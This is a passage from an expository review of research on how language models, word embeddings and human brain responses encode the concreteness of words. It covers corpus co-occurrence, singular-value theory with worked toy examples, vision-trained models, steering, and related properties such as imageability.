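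People and models also agree less about what abstract words mean than about how abstract they are. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, asked 21 models to list what comes to mind for 293 abstract nouns, then sorted the answers into four categories, such as emotions and word associations. For each noun, they compared the mix of categories with the mix in people's answers. The best model's correlation with people was 0.37, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. Models listed more word associations and fewer emotions and inner states than people did.

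Larger models did no better at this task. They did do better when Chlapanis and colleagues asked models to rate 751 nouns on 14 properties, where the best model scored 0.76 against a human ceiling of about 0.89. A model can therefore identify *justice* as abstract, and rate how strongly it relates to morality or emotion, without associating it with the same things people do.

### Concreteness in brain responses

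Brain activity is worth examining too, partly because similarity judgments depend on what participants choose to pay attention to. Tuckute, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Two-Dimensional Space of Linguistic Representations Shared Across Individuals*, played 200 varied sentences to eight people in an MRI scanner and applied singular value decomposition to their brain responses. Only two components helped predict the responses of a person left out of the analysis, and together they account for about 32% of the explainable variance. The first tracks how hard a sentence is to process, including how frequent its words are, and the second runs from concrete to abstract. This resembles Hollis and Westbury's result for word2vec, where the first component was word frequency and the second was concreteness.

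Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, connected this second component to a language model. They used sparse autoencoder features from Gemma 2 2B to predict the responses of voxels, the small units of a brain scan. For each person, they selected 20 voxels that respond most to abstract sentences and 20 that respond most to concrete ones. A feature for scenes and locations predicted a weaker response in 156 of the 160 abstract voxels, and a feature for emotions and relationships predicted a stronger response in 144 of them.

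A feature for people involved in events predicted weaker responses in abstract voxels but did not reliably predict responses in concrete ones, so the two ends were not exact opposites. A single axis hides this, because anything that moves a sentence away from one end must move it towards the other. Lepori and colleagues also found that the best predictors came mainly from the first 128 of the autoencoder's features, of which there are about 32,000. The autoencoder learns a few broad features first and then adds finer ones, so the best predictors were among the model's most general features. The distinctions that people's brains and Gemma share, including the one between abstract and concrete, are therefore probably not minor details of the model's representation.

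Kolling and Toneva (2026), in *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations*, also find less direct evidence that concrete content matters more. They scored the words of spoken stories on 65 properties and compared these scores with Llama 2 7B's hidden states as predictors of seven listeners' brain activity. The two predictors overlapped more for the ten properties with the most concrete names, such as *face* and *music*, than for the ten with the most abstract names, such as *cognition* and *pleasant*. A property with a concrete name can still apply to abstract words, so this doesn't compare concrete words with abstract ones. No single property accounted for more than about 3% of the overlap, though removing the 20 most important reduced it by 27%.

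Yao and colleagues ran the nearest equivalent of the removal test in newer models by switching off the neurons that best predicted concreteness. They measured the models' ratings and how well the hidden states predicted brain activity. In the angular gyrus, a region that responds to concrete concepts, the prediction score for Gemma2-9B fell by 0.042 without the selected neurons and rose by 0.004 without random ones. For Qwen3-8B, it fell by 0.010 and rose by 0.032. These changes are small compared with the models' average scores in the language regions, which were between 0.45 and 0.56.

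Averaging over people can also make a brain axis look more uniform than it is. Botch (2024) reports that brain patterns for concreteness were stable across stories but relatively specific to each listener, while patterns for abstractness varied both within and between listeners.

### Steering a model along axes from brain recordings

In *Brain-Grounded Axes for Reading and Steering LLM States* (December 2025), Andric tried to use brain activity to find directions in a language model. The MEG recordings came from 12 people listening to 60 Chinese stories. Andric measured how steadily the signals at different sensors stayed in step, estimated a typical pattern for each word, and averaged the patterns across people. Andric then extracted 20 axes with independent component analysis, a relative of PCA that looks for statistically independent components instead of ranking them by variance. Linear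 probes were trained to predict a word's position on each axis from the hidden states of TinyLlama, a small language model, and Andric used the probes' directions to steer the model.

None of the axes tracked concreteness closely. The best match had a correlation of −0.128 with concreteness ratings, so it shares less than 2% of its variation with them. Andric named this axis animacy because it separates living from non-living things more clearly than concrete from abstract ones. A probe trained on TinyLlama's hidden states predicted words' positions on the axis well, with a correlation of 0.62 for words it had not seen, but this is evidence about animacy rather than concreteness.

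The weak match is little evidence about whether the brain represents concreteness. To reduce noise, Andric replaced each word's recorded pattern with one that a regression predicted from the word's frequency, its part of speech and the change in a GPT model's embedding. The axes can reflect concreteness only to the extent that these inputs do. The axis that worked best for steering, which tracks word frequency, also depends on them. When Andric rebuilt the patterns without frequency as an input, the correlation between the new version of this axis and the original fell to 0.19.

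Steering TinyLlama along the frequency axis changed how common the words in its output were, while steering it in a random direction did not. Steering along an axis that separates function words such as *the* from content words also worked in TinyLlama, GPT-2 and Qwen2-0.5B. Steering along the animacy axis slightly changed how often TinyLlama mentioned living things, by 0.17 standard deviations. Andric did not test whether the output became more concrete or more abstract, though this would only have required looking up concreteness ratings for the words in the steered texts.

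## Why would training on text separate concrete words from abstract ones?

People use concrete and abstract words in different sentences, and a model that learns to predict words gives different vectors to words that occur in different sentences. This is enough to explain why models trained only on text contain a concreteness direction. It doesn't explain why that direction should account for the most variance, because any regular difference in word use can also produce a direction. Training on images can raise the share of variance that concreteness accounts for relative to other directions, as it did in the version of BERT trained on captioned photographs, but the evidence for this in recent models is weak.

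### The company that words keep

Frassinelli and Schulte im Walde (2019), in *Distributional Interaction of Concreteness and Abstractness in Verb–Noun Subcategorisation*, counted which nouns occur with which verbs. Using concreteness ratings by Brysbaert and colleagues, they selected the 1,000 most concrete nouns (rated 4.86 to 5.00), the 1,000 most abstract nouns (1.04 to 1.76), the 500 most concrete verbs and the 500 most abstract verbs. In a 10-billion-word corpus of English web text, they found 11.7 million cases where one of these nouns was the subject, direct object or prepositional object of one of these verbs. They measured the average concreteness of the nouns.

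| Role of the noun | With abstract verbs | With concrete verbs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 3.57 | 4.41 | 0.84 |
| Subject of a passive verb | 3.34 | 4.20 | 0.86 |
| Direct object | 2.65 | 4.30 | 1.65 |
| Object of a preposition | 3.10 | 4.20 | 1.10 |

No noun in the study has a rating near 3, so these averages mostly reflect the proportion of nouns that are concrete. If the abstract nouns average about 1.6 and the concrete ones about 4.9, then roughly 80% of the direct objects of concrete verbs are concrete, compared with about a third for abstract verbs. Subjects differ less. Even abstract verbs have concrete subjects more than half the time, because whoever needs or believes something is usually a person, and words for people are concrete.

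Many of the exceptions are figures of speech. People *carry* risks as well as bags, and *catch* moments as well as insects. The concreteness of nouns also varies with the preposition before them. Nouns after *in* average 4.01, while those after *for*, as in "need for a purpose", average 3.15.

Earlier corpus studies, which Frassinelli and Schulte im Walde summarise, also found that concrete words tend to occur with concrete words and abstract words with abstract ones. Some theories of cognition instead predict that both kinds of word should occur mostly with concrete words, because concrete information connects both kinds to the world.

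The study used only the most concrete and most abstract words, so the differences would be smaller for ordinary vocabulary. It also didn't compare words on any other property. Verbs of eating presumably occur with nouns for food, and verbs of praise with nouns for good things, perhaps just as reliably.

### From counts to directions

For static embeddings, the step from counts to geometry is well understood. Word2vec and similar methods learn only from how often words occur near each other. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, summarise these counts in a matrix with the entries

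Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)),

where Pᵢⱼ is how often words i and j occur together and PᵢPⱼ is how often they would do so by chance. Two words that occur together twice as often as chance get (2 − 1)/1.5 = 0.67, and two that do so half as often get (0.5 − 1)/0.75 = −0.67.

Suppose the concrete words *limestone* and *volcano* and the abstract words *justice* and *censorship* score 0.67 with words of their own kind, including themselves, and −0.67 with words of the other kind. One eigenvector then accounts for the whole matrix of scores, with equal positive values for the concrete words and equal negative values for the abstract ones. According to *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), the first principal component of such embeddings encodes the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, the second encodes the one with the next largest,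 and so on. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (2025) reports that a solvable model closely related to word2vec learns these directions one at a time. For these embeddings, concreteness is therefore the first component exactly when it is the strongest pattern in the text's co-occurrence counts.

Language models predict the next word from everything before it, so the relevant matrix has words as rows and contexts as columns. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, start from a matrix S with a 1 wherever the training text contains that word after that context, and a 0 elsewhere. They subtract each column's average to get a centred matrix S̃, and split it by singular value decomposition:

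S̃ = UΣVᵀ.

Each column of U is a pattern over words, the matching column of V is a pattern over contexts, and the matching singular value σ in Σ is the strength of the pair. In this theory, long training moves the word vectors towards UΣ^½ and the context vectors towards VΣ^½, apart from a shared rotation. The vectors therefore end up factorising S̃, even though the model never builds that matrix.

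### Four words and four contexts

The invented training text here allows these next words:

| Next word | "Tourists photographed the" | "Smoke drifted over the" | "The essay defined" | "The town was built on" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *limestone* | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *volcano* | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *justice* | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *censorship* | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Every column averages ½, so centring turns each 1 into ½ and each 0 into −½. Apart from sign, the centred columns contain only two patterns. The first, a = (½, ½, −½, −½), separates concrete words from abstract ones. It appears in the first two columns and, with its signs reversed, in the third. The second, b = (½, −½, ½, −½), appears in the last column and separates *limestone* and *justice* from the two words for threatening things.

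Both patterns have length 1 and are at right angles, so we can read off the decomposition. The singular value for a is √(1 + 1 + 1) = √3 ≈ 1.73, because three columns contain it, and the singular value for b is 1. Multiplying each pattern by the square root of its singular value gives the word vectors: *limestone* (0.66, 0.50), *volcano* (0.66, −0.50), *justice* (−0.66, 0.50) and *censorship* (−0.66, −0.50). Concreteness is the first principal component and accounts for √3/(√3 + 1) = 63% of the variance.

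Concreteness also emerges first in training. Zhao and Thrampoulidis show that, under simplifying assumptions, a factor emerges after a time proportional to 1/σ. Here the concreteness factor would emerge in 58% (1/1.73) of the time the other factor takes.

Now the second and third contexts change to "The villagers feared the" and "The region suffered from the", and only *volcano* and *censorship* follow either of them. The words and their concreteness ratings stay the same. Three columns then contain b, with either sign, and only one contains a, so the singular values swap. The threat contrast becomes the first component, with 63% of the variance, and the model learns it first. Concreteness falls to 37%.

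The theory predicts that the main axis will be the strongest contrast in the contexts words appear in, but it doesn't predict which contrast that is, so we have to look at real text to find out.

The matrix also ignores frequency, so a word that follows a context a thousand times gets the same 1 as a word that follows it once. This weakens the link to the corpus figures, which are about frequency. If all four words follow a context at least once, its column is all 1s. Centring turns these into zeros, so the context contributes nothing. A short context such as "carried the" can precede both *bag* and *risk*, so it may do little to separate them in S̃. Longer contexts usually rule out more words.

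### How far does the theory reach?

Zhao and Thrampoulidis assume that the model can give every context any vector, which leaves out how a transformer computes one. They also assume that the vectors have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has words, but Gemma 3 270M has 640 dimensions, and its 170 million embedding parameters imply a vocabulary of about 265,000 tokens. The theory describes the limit of very long training. Its result about the order of learning applies to a squared-error loss, while language models train with cross-entropy. S̃ is also only a substitute for the matrix that the theory yields. The two provably match only in symmetric cases, though experiments suggest that S̃ is a good approximation elsewhere.

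The tests on artificial data fit this explanation well. With sentences of the form "The organism that grows roots is …", the first factor separated plants from animals, and the second separated mammals from other animals. A two-layer transformer learned broad classes such as animals and plants by its 20th pass through the data, and narrower ones such as "lives in water" between the 40th and 200th passes.

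The first factor was much less clear on real text. Zhao and Thrampoulidis took 1,000 words and 10,000 short contexts from children's stories, and the same numbers from Wikipedia. Single factors generally had no clear meaning, but combining the signs of the first five to seven picked out recognisable groups, such as past-tense verbs, proper names and months. Most of the groups were grammatical, which they attribute to the short contexts and small samples. To see whether richer text gives richer groups, they also applied the method to GPT-2's word vectors, and again found groups with recognisable meanings. They did not compare any factor with concreteness ratings.

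Nava and Wyart's version of the theory comes closer to predicting concreteness. They use WordNet, a database that arranges nouns from general to specific, and find that nouns closer together in it occur together more often. They prove that if co-occurrence depends only on distance in the hierarchy, the leading components separate its broadest branches first and then finer ones. They confirm this pattern in word2vec embeddings and in the unembedding matrix of Gemma 2B, using small trees of 15 words. In an example about organisms, the first component is nearly the same for every word and the second separates animals from plants.

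WordNet's broadest division of nouns is between physical entities and abstractions. If the rule held for the whole hierarchy, something close to concreteness would be the first real contrast. But Nava and Wyart did not test trees of that size, and in their model the top split's lead over the next ones shrinks as the hierarchy gets deeper. In the organism example, the co-occurrence measure falls by about 70% with each step through the tree. With so little signal between distant words, noise could easily change the order of the splits in a large vocabulary.

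Large models seem to acquire broad categories early. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the unembedding matrices of the Pythia models at many points in training. The probes began to detect WordNet's broad categories, such as nouns for animals, between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training. This fits the idea that coarse distinctions come first, but a probe does not show how much variance a category accounts for, and none of the probes tested for concreteness.

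Early structure may not last, either. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) simulates a model that learns eight labels, one for each combination of two colours and four shapes. The model's vectors first reflected shared colours and shapes, but with further training this structure faded and the vectors moved towards being equally far apart. Each input in the simulation has exactly one correct label, whereas many contexts in language allow several next words. In Zhao and Thrampoulidis's account, these shared contexts keep similar words together.

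### What do images add?

A photograph can work like an extra context. In the second version of the example, the singular value is 1.73 for the threat contrast and 1 for concreteness. Suppose the training data also include three photographs, each with a caption that could mention *limestone* or *volcano* but not *justice* or *censorship*. Four columns now contain the concreteness pattern, so its singular value rises to √4 = 2, which is larger than the threat contrast's.

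This is a simplification, since BERT learned from captions by matching them to pictures, not by predicting words. But it suggests why training on pictures favours concrete words. Training a model to tell photographs apart rewards it for distinguishing visible things, and words like *faithful* seldom help with that.

The most direct evidence for current models comes from Roy and colleagues, who compared the Llama vision models with their text-only counterparts. In maps of word vectors, equally concrete words formed tighter groups in the vision models. The researchers also compared the models' behaviour in three tests. All the prompts were without images, so that any difference would come from training.

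In the first, the models answered about 12,000 questions from seven standard sets, and each question was scored by the average concreteness rating of its words. The smaller vision model got 77.5% right and its text-only counterpart got 68.0%. The larger vision model got 85.5% and its counterpart 78.8%. In both pairs, the gap was widest for the most concrete questions.

PIQA, a set of two-choice questions about practical knowledge of physical objects, has a large influence on this result. Guessing would score 50%, but the smaller text-only model scored 35.3%, which looks more like trouble with the answer format than ignorance of objects. Its vision counterpart scored 71.9%. PIQA supplies 8% of the questions but 31% of the smaller pair's total gain, and without it the gain drops from 9.5 to 7.1 points. PIQA's questions are probably among the more concrete ones, so they may also account for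 part of the widening gap.

The second test measured attention entropy, which is high when a model spreads its attention over many earlier tokens and low when it concentrates on a few. Concrete words had slightly lower entropy. In the smaller pair of models, the correlation between concreteness and entropy, averaged over layers, was −0.12 for the text-only model and −0.16 for the vision model. In the larger pair, it was −0.02 and −0.10. Even at −0.16, concreteness and entropy share less than 3% of their variation. Roy and colleagues also gave a concreteness of 0 to function words missing from the ratings, so part of the correlation may reflect grammar rather than concreteness.

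In the third test, the larger models rated the concreteness of words in the questions, and Roy and colleagues measured how far the distribution of each word's ratings differed from people's. The average divergence was 9.4 for the vision model and 10.1 for the text-only one, where 0 would be a perfect match. Only the vision model's divergence fell reliably as words became more concrete. But both averages are very high. If two groups of raters split 90–10 and 10–90 between two answers, the divergence is less than 3. A mismatch in scales may partly explain the high figures, because the prompt asked for ratings from 1 to 7, while people had used 1 to 5, and Roy and colleagues do not mention converting them.

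It is also uncertain how much of any difference comes from images. According to Meta's *Llama 3.2* (2024), the company added image-processing layers to the text models and left the language model's weights unchanged while training those layers, to preserve its text abilities. Both models should therefore use the same language weights for a prompt without an image, which makes a gain of 9.5 points hard to explain. Meta also describes later training on instructions and preferred answers, but Roy and colleagues tested versions without that training on the questions. The gain may therefore come from differences in how the models were run. The concreteness ratings came from instruction-trained versions, so the later training could have affected them, whether or not images also did.

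### Which features can a model learn from text?

A model can learn from text that *flower* is concrete but learn little about how a flower smells. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, asked four models to rate about 4,400 words on 18 properties, with the same instructions people had received. Six of the properties concern the senses, five concern actions with parts of the body, and seven, including concreteness and valence, do not refer to a particular sense or movement.

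They then compared how well a model agrees with a person and how well two people agree. The table gives the model's shortfall in standard deviations, so 0 means the model agrees with a person as well as another person does, and a negative number means it agrees better.

| Property | GPT-3.5 (text only) | GPT-4 (text and images) | PaLM (text only) | Gemini (text and images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
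| Concreteness | 0.20 | −0.75 | 1.97 | 0.08 |
| Ease of imagining | 1.60 | −0.71 | 2.14 | 0.61 |
| Sight | 1.44 | −0.47 | 2.10 | 1.79 |
| Smell | 2.26 | 0.30 | 4.85 | 4.22 |
| Taste | 2.79 | 0.05 | 5.46 | 5.03 |
| Actions with hand or arm | 1.16 | −0.40 | 2.19 | 1.85 |

By this measure, all four models did better on concreteness than on any of the six senses. GPT-3.5 came close to human agreement on concreteness, though it was trained only on text. Across all 18 properties, the models showed no detectable shortfall in 16 of 28 comparisons for the general properties, 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for actions. Xu and colleagues suggest that people may describe movements less often than other things, which would leave text-only models with less to learn from.

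The models trained on images improved most on properties related to sight. How closely a property is related to sight accounts for 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and 26% in Gemini's over PaLM. But GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in other ways besides its access to images. In the comparison between individuals, its largest improvement was in taste, which has almost no correlation with sight in people's ratings (0.01). Better learning from text is a likelier cause of that improvement than images. All four models are now several generations old, so current models may not share their weaknesses with smell and taste.

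### Do models need images for concreteness to be prominent?

This evidence could mean that text already contains the distinction and images only sharpen it. It could also mean that a model trained only on text represents concreteness as one contrast among many, and that concreteness becomes prominent only with perceptual training.

The first reading is right that the distinction is there. Verbs and their objects differ strongly in concreteness, static embeddings trained on text predict concreteness ratings well, and GPT-3.5 rated concreteness almost as people do. The main support for the second reading is that concreteness became the first component in BERT only after training on captioned photographs. This does not show that images are necessary, because concreteness was already the second component in ordinary word2vec embeddings, and a different selection of text could in principle move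 it up. In the example, changing two contexts was enough to swap the two components.

Captions are an unusual kind of text, with many words for objects and places. One could separate the effect of the photographs from that of the captions by training two copies of a model on the same captions, giving only one copy the photographs, and running PCA on both.

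## Is concreteness one property or several that go together?

Concreteness ratings correlate with several other properties of words. People can more easily picture concrete words than abstract ones, and more easily think of situations in which they would come up. Abstract words are somewhat more social and, by some measures, slightly more emotional. A direction that predicts concreteness ratings may therefore track one of these properties, or a mixture of them. Concreteness also seems to affect how a word's vector moves when the context changes. When researchers varied the prompt around a word, the vectors of concrete words moved in more similar directions than those of abstract words.

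### What goes with concreteness?

Imageability is how easily a word brings an image to mind. It correlates with concreteness at 0.93 over the 40 German nouns used by Iaia and colleagues, and at 0.88 in *Valence, arousal, familiarity, concreteness, and imageability ratings for 292 two-character Chinese nouns*, but at only 0.64 over the 1,609 English words in *Now you see it, now you don't*. The German figure may be high partly because many of the nouns are very concrete or very abstract, and partly because the imageability scores are automatic estimates, not people's ratings.

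A word's concreteness and imageability can differ. On seven-point scales, *eternal* scores 2.14 for concreteness but 4.03 for imageability. Löhr's *What Are Abstract Concepts?* (2021) gives the similar example of *etiquette*, which scores 252 for concreteness and 388 for imageability on scales from 100 to 700. Dellantonio, Job and Mulatti recount in *Imageability* (2014) that abstract words that are easy to imagine tend to have strong emotional connotations.

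This overlap makes it hard to say what a direction represents. Suppose a direction's scores correlate with concreteness at 0.85, as Wartena's did for English nouns, and that concreteness correlates with imageability at r. The direction's correlation with imageability must then lie within

0.85r ± √((1 − 0.85²)(1 − r²)).

The direction's correlation with imageability could be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.98 if r is 0.93, and from 0.14 to 0.95 if r is 0.64. In both cases, the direction could match imageability better than it matches concreteness, and only a comparison with imageability ratings would show whether it does.

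Social content overlaps less with concreteness. *Quantifying social semantics* (Diveica, Pexman and Binney, 2022) reports ratings of how socially relevant 8,388 English words are, from 1 to 7. *Friendship* scored 7.00, *democracy* 6.65 and *eucalyptus* 1.05. The ratings correlate with concreteness at −0.32, so the two share about 10% of their variation. *Mother*, for example, is a concrete word but scores 6.67. CharlesL's word list has few such words, so those experiments cannot separate the two properties.

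Context availability is how easily people can think of a specific situation in which a word or sentence would appear. Raters in *Fine-Grained Semantic Categorization across the Abstract and Concrete Domains* scored it from 1 to 7. In *Are the concepts of emotion special?*, words for things people can perceive had higher context availability than other words. This gap was about three times as large for non-emotion words as for emotion words.

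Iaia and colleagues tested some of these alternatives in an appendix. They removed imageability, valence and arousal from the models' word vectors, one at a time, using the same method as for concreteness. None lowered the models' agreement with people as much as removing concreteness did. This is some evidence that concreteness matters more to that agreement than valence or arousal, although the researchers had chosen the nouns to vary in concreteness, not in emotion.

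The comparison with imageability is harder to interpret. Imageability and concreteness have a correlation of 0.93, so imageability accounts for 86% of the variation in concreteness, and removing either should have nearly the same effect. But Iaia and colleagues fitted their regressions to about 770 other nouns, and the two properties may be less closely related among those.

### Are abstract words more emotional?

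Some psychologists propose that abstract words such as *freedom* get part of their meaning from emotional experience, much as concrete words get theirs from the senses. In *The Emotions of Abstract Words* (2018), Lenci, Lebani and Passaro asked whether patterns in text could explain the link between abstractness and emotion, using 417 Italian nouns that people had rated for abstractness.

They started from 163 nouns with strong ties to particular emotions, many supplied by 60 Italian speakers. They built a vector of 300 numbers for each word from the words that occur near it in newspaper and web text. A noun's emotion score is the sum of its cosine similarities to the average vectors for joy, anger, disgust, fear, sadness and trust, so pleasant and unpleasant feelings both raise it. They also took the 100 words most strongly associated with each noun. The average emotion score of these words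 measures how emotional the noun's contexts are, and the average strength of the associations measures how rich those contexts are.

Lenci and colleagues found that abstract nouns had higher emotion scores than concrete ones and occurred in more emotional contexts. These two measures correlated at 0.91. Concrete nouns had richer contexts. The emotion and context measures, together with word frequency, accounted for 67% of the variation in the abstractness ratings. This rose to 82% when the researchers allowed for curved relationships and interactions and dropped 17 outlying nouns. They conclude that the emotional content of abstract words might be a by-product of the words they occur with. *Pollution*, for example, may seem negative partly because it occurs near *danger*, *sick* and *harm*.

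However, the emotion score may partly measure abstractness. The starting nouns include the Italian words for *panic*, *hate*, *bitterness* and *misery*, which are abstract. If the vectors contain a concreteness direction, even unemotional abstract nouns will tend to be closer to these words than concrete nouns are. Also measuring each noun's similarity to a set of unemotional abstract nouns would show how much of the score is due to emotion.

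The link between concreteness and emotion is much weaker in people's own ratings. Winter (2023), in *Abstract concepts and emotion*, found that words rated strongly positive or strongly negative were less concrete on average than neutral ones in English and in eight of ten other languages, with Mandarin and Cantonese as the exceptions. But in the largest English dataset, this pattern accounted for only 2.8% of the variation in concreteness.

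A minority of words may be enough to produce the pattern in which concrete words are more neutral than abstract ones. Winter generated 100 imaginary words with no relation between concreteness and valence (how pleasant or unpleasant a word is), then added 30 that were concrete and neutral. The combined set showed a significant pattern, even though most of the words did not follow it. In the real English data, the pattern disappeared or slightly reversed once Winter accounted for clusters of words. This counts against Hollis and Westbury's view that judgments of concreteness are themselves emotional, at least if emotion means valence.

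More abstract words were more emotional according to the concreteness ratings, but when Winter used ratings of sensory experience instead, words with stronger links to the senses were more emotional. Winter points out that Brysbaert and colleagues told their raters that the meaning of abstract words depends on language. The abstract end of the scale may therefore measure dependence on language as well as distance from the senses. If so, a direction fitted to these ratings would reflect both.

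### Is concreteness a natural kind?

Philosophers call a category a natural kind if its members share something that explains why they behave alike. Gold is a standard example, because all gold atoms have 79 protons, which explains much of how gold behaves. Things that weigh less than a kilogram are not a natural kind, since they have little else in common.

Löhr (2024), in *Does the mind care about whether a word is abstract or concrete?*, argues that concreteness is probably not a natural kind. Löhr sees surprisingly little reason to believe that the mind distinguishes abstract from concrete words at all, though many psychologists assume that concrete words are easier to process because they are concrete. According to Iaia and colleagues, Löhr suggests that imageability and context availability may cause the effects attributed to concreteness.

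Some experiments support this. *Distributional Measures of Semantic Abstraction* describes work by Schwanenflugel and Shoben in which people read abstract and concrete words equally fast in suitable contexts. Connell and Lynott (2012) found in *Strength of perceptual experience predicts word processing performance* that the strength of a word's links to the senses predicted people's performance better than concreteness or imageability did.

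Löhr's earlier paper also criticises the ratings themselves, partly because many words are ambiguous and partly because the usual definition of concreteness causes trouble. Anyone can see and touch a manager, but a child will not learn what a manager is that way. *Red* and *running* do not name physical objects, yet people could plausibly learn both by looking. (The instructions by Brysbaert and colleagues avoid this last problem, because they treat *sweet* and *jump* as concrete.)

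In that paper, however, Löhr keeps the distinction and proposes a better definition. A concept is concrete if people can directly perceive, feel or act out its typical features, and if representing those features could reasonably be enough to have the concept. *Ball* and *running* are concrete by this definition, but *atom* and *democracy* are not.

A scale can also be useful without measuring a single property. Socioeconomic status combines income, education and occupation, and researchers use it to predict health. Concreteness ratings are useful in the same way. *CONcreTEXT norms* (Montefinese, Gregori and colleagues, 2023) found that people's ratings were highly reliable even for words in sentences. Language models can also reproduce the ratings. In *How well do large language models mirror human cognition of word concepts?*, Hagihara and Miyazawa (2026) asked four models to rate 695 words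 that children learn early. The models' ratings correlated with people's at more than 0.82 for both concreteness and imageability, but at less than 0.45 for arousal.

Löhr's argument is about minds, but the same question applies to a model. A direction can predict concreteness ratings even if the model represents only the separate properties behind them. Suppose each word's vector has three coordinates, which measure how easy the word is to picture, how easily a context comes to mind, and how little the word has to do with society. Each coordinate has a variance of 1, and people's concreteness rating is the sum of the three.

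If the three properties are unrelated, every direction has the same variance, so PCA does not single out concreteness. A regression on the ratings still finds the direction (1, 1, 1), which predicts them perfectly, although it correlates with each property at only 1/√3 = 0.58. If each pair of properties instead correlates at 0.5, the variance along (1, 1, 1) rises to 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2, out of a total of 3. Concreteness then becomes the first component, with 67% of the variance, even though the vectors still contain only the same three properties.

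Even a first component that closely matches concreteness could therefore reflect several correlated properties. To find out, researchers need words that break the usual correlations, such as *mother* (concrete and social) and *etiquette* (abstract but fairly easy to picture). They could then check which ratings best predict these words' positions on the component.

### How prompts move a word

In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) studied how a word's vector changes between prompts. They used 23 base models (models not further trained to follow instructions) with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They chose about 1,000 words so that concreteness was almost unrelated to density, which measures how similar a word's word2vec vector is to those of other words.

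Every prompt ended with the word, so the word's hidden state could reflect the whole instruction. The neutral prompt put "Thinking of the following concept:" before the word. Five other prompts stressed the word's category, its sensory properties, a typical situation, the feelings it evokes, or general knowledge about it. The sensory prompt, for example, put "Thinking of the sensory and perceptual properties of" before the word.

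The displacement of a word w under a prompt τ is

φ(w, τ) = r(w, τ) − r(w, τ₀),

where r is the hidden state at the word and τ₀ is the neutral prompt. If *limestone* is at (5, 1) under the neutral prompt and at (8, 2) under the sensory prompt, its displacement is (3, 1).

Hu and colleagues measured how far each word moved, relative to the length of its original vector. They also measured directional deviation, the angle between a word's displacement and the average direction of all the words' displacements under the same prompt. Suppose the other displacements are (3, −1) for *volcano*, (1, 1) for *justice* and (1, −1) for *censorship*. The average direction is then (1, 0). *Limestone* and *volcano* deviate from it by 18 degrees, and *justice* and *censorship* by 45 degrees.

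The table shows how these measures correlate with concreteness in the four models for which Hu and colleagues report the result. The percentages are depths in the network, so 25% is a quarter of the way through the layers.

| Model | Deviation, 25% | Deviation, 50% | Deviation, 75% | Distance, 25% | Distance, 50% | Distance, 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.41 | −0.24 | −0.27 | −0.09 | −0.04 | 0.22 |
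| Llama3.1-8B | −0.36 | −0.32 | −0.25 | −0.07 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Ministral3-8B | −0.32 | −0.25 | −0.21 | −0.13 | −0.07 | 0.09 |
| Gemma2-9B | −0.22 | −0.23 | −0.28 | −0.11 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

More concrete words deviate less from the average direction in every model and at every depth. The correlations range from −0.21 to −0.41, so concreteness accounts for 4% to 17% of the variation in how words rank on deviation. Its relationship with distance changes with depth, as concrete words move slightly less than abstract ones in early layers and slightly more in late ones. Density predicts distance better, since words with many close neighbours move less at all three depths (−0.22 to −0.32).

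Hu and colleagues take this to mean that abstract words move in more variable directions when the prompt changes. But their measure compares different words under the same prompt, so it doesn't measure how much one word's direction varies across prompts. *Justice* could depart from the average in the same way under all five prompts and still have a high deviation.

Abstract words could also have high deviations if they all moved in the same direction, away from an average that mostly followed the concrete words. Hu and colleagues partly address this by repeating the analysis within groups of similarly concrete words, and the trend remained. If they measured each word against its own group's average, then abstract words do move in more varied directions than concrete ones. Ambiguity could contribute, since a word with several senses has more ways to move. Differences in frequency or part of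 speech could also contribute.

### Displacements and positions are different things

Hu and colleagues also ran PCA on the displacements, after scaling each to length 1. In the same four models, the first component explains only 7.3% to 14.6% of the variance. They conclude that no single direction dominates how context moves words.

But PCA first subtracts the average displacement, which is large. Words typically move at an angle of 38 to 50 degrees to the average direction, and at 45 degrees, half of a displacement's squared length lies along that direction. Each prompt therefore moves all the words partly in the same direction, and the 7.3% to 14.6% describes only the differences that remain. That share is still far more than the 0.1% or so that each component would have if about 1,000 components split the total evenly.

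The PCA result also concerns how context moves words, not the first component of the words' positions. Suppose *limestone* starts at (10, 0) and moves to (10, 1), while *justice* starts at (−10, 0) and moves to (−10, −1). The first component of the starting positions is the horizontal axis, which separates the concrete word from the abstract one. The displacements are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so their first component is the vertical axis. We therefore can't tell from a low figure for displacements whether a concreteness axis dominates the positions.

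The patterns of movement are similar in different models. Hu and colleagues set aside a fifth of the words and predicted each one's displacement in one model from the displacements of the remaining words. They gave the most weight to the words whose displacements were most similar to that word's in a second model, Qwen2.5-7B. In all three models they tried, this predicted both distance and direction better than shuffled weights did. The similarity between models could come from many things besides concreteness, including similar training texts.

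### Do abstract words form one group?

The results on direction suggest that concreteness may be reflected in the stability of a word's representation as well as its position. A change of prompt may affect a concrete word much as it affects other words, but affect an abstract word in a way more particular to that word. This would fit CharlesL's finding that fewer features were consistently active for abstract words, though that finding comes from only ten words of each kind.

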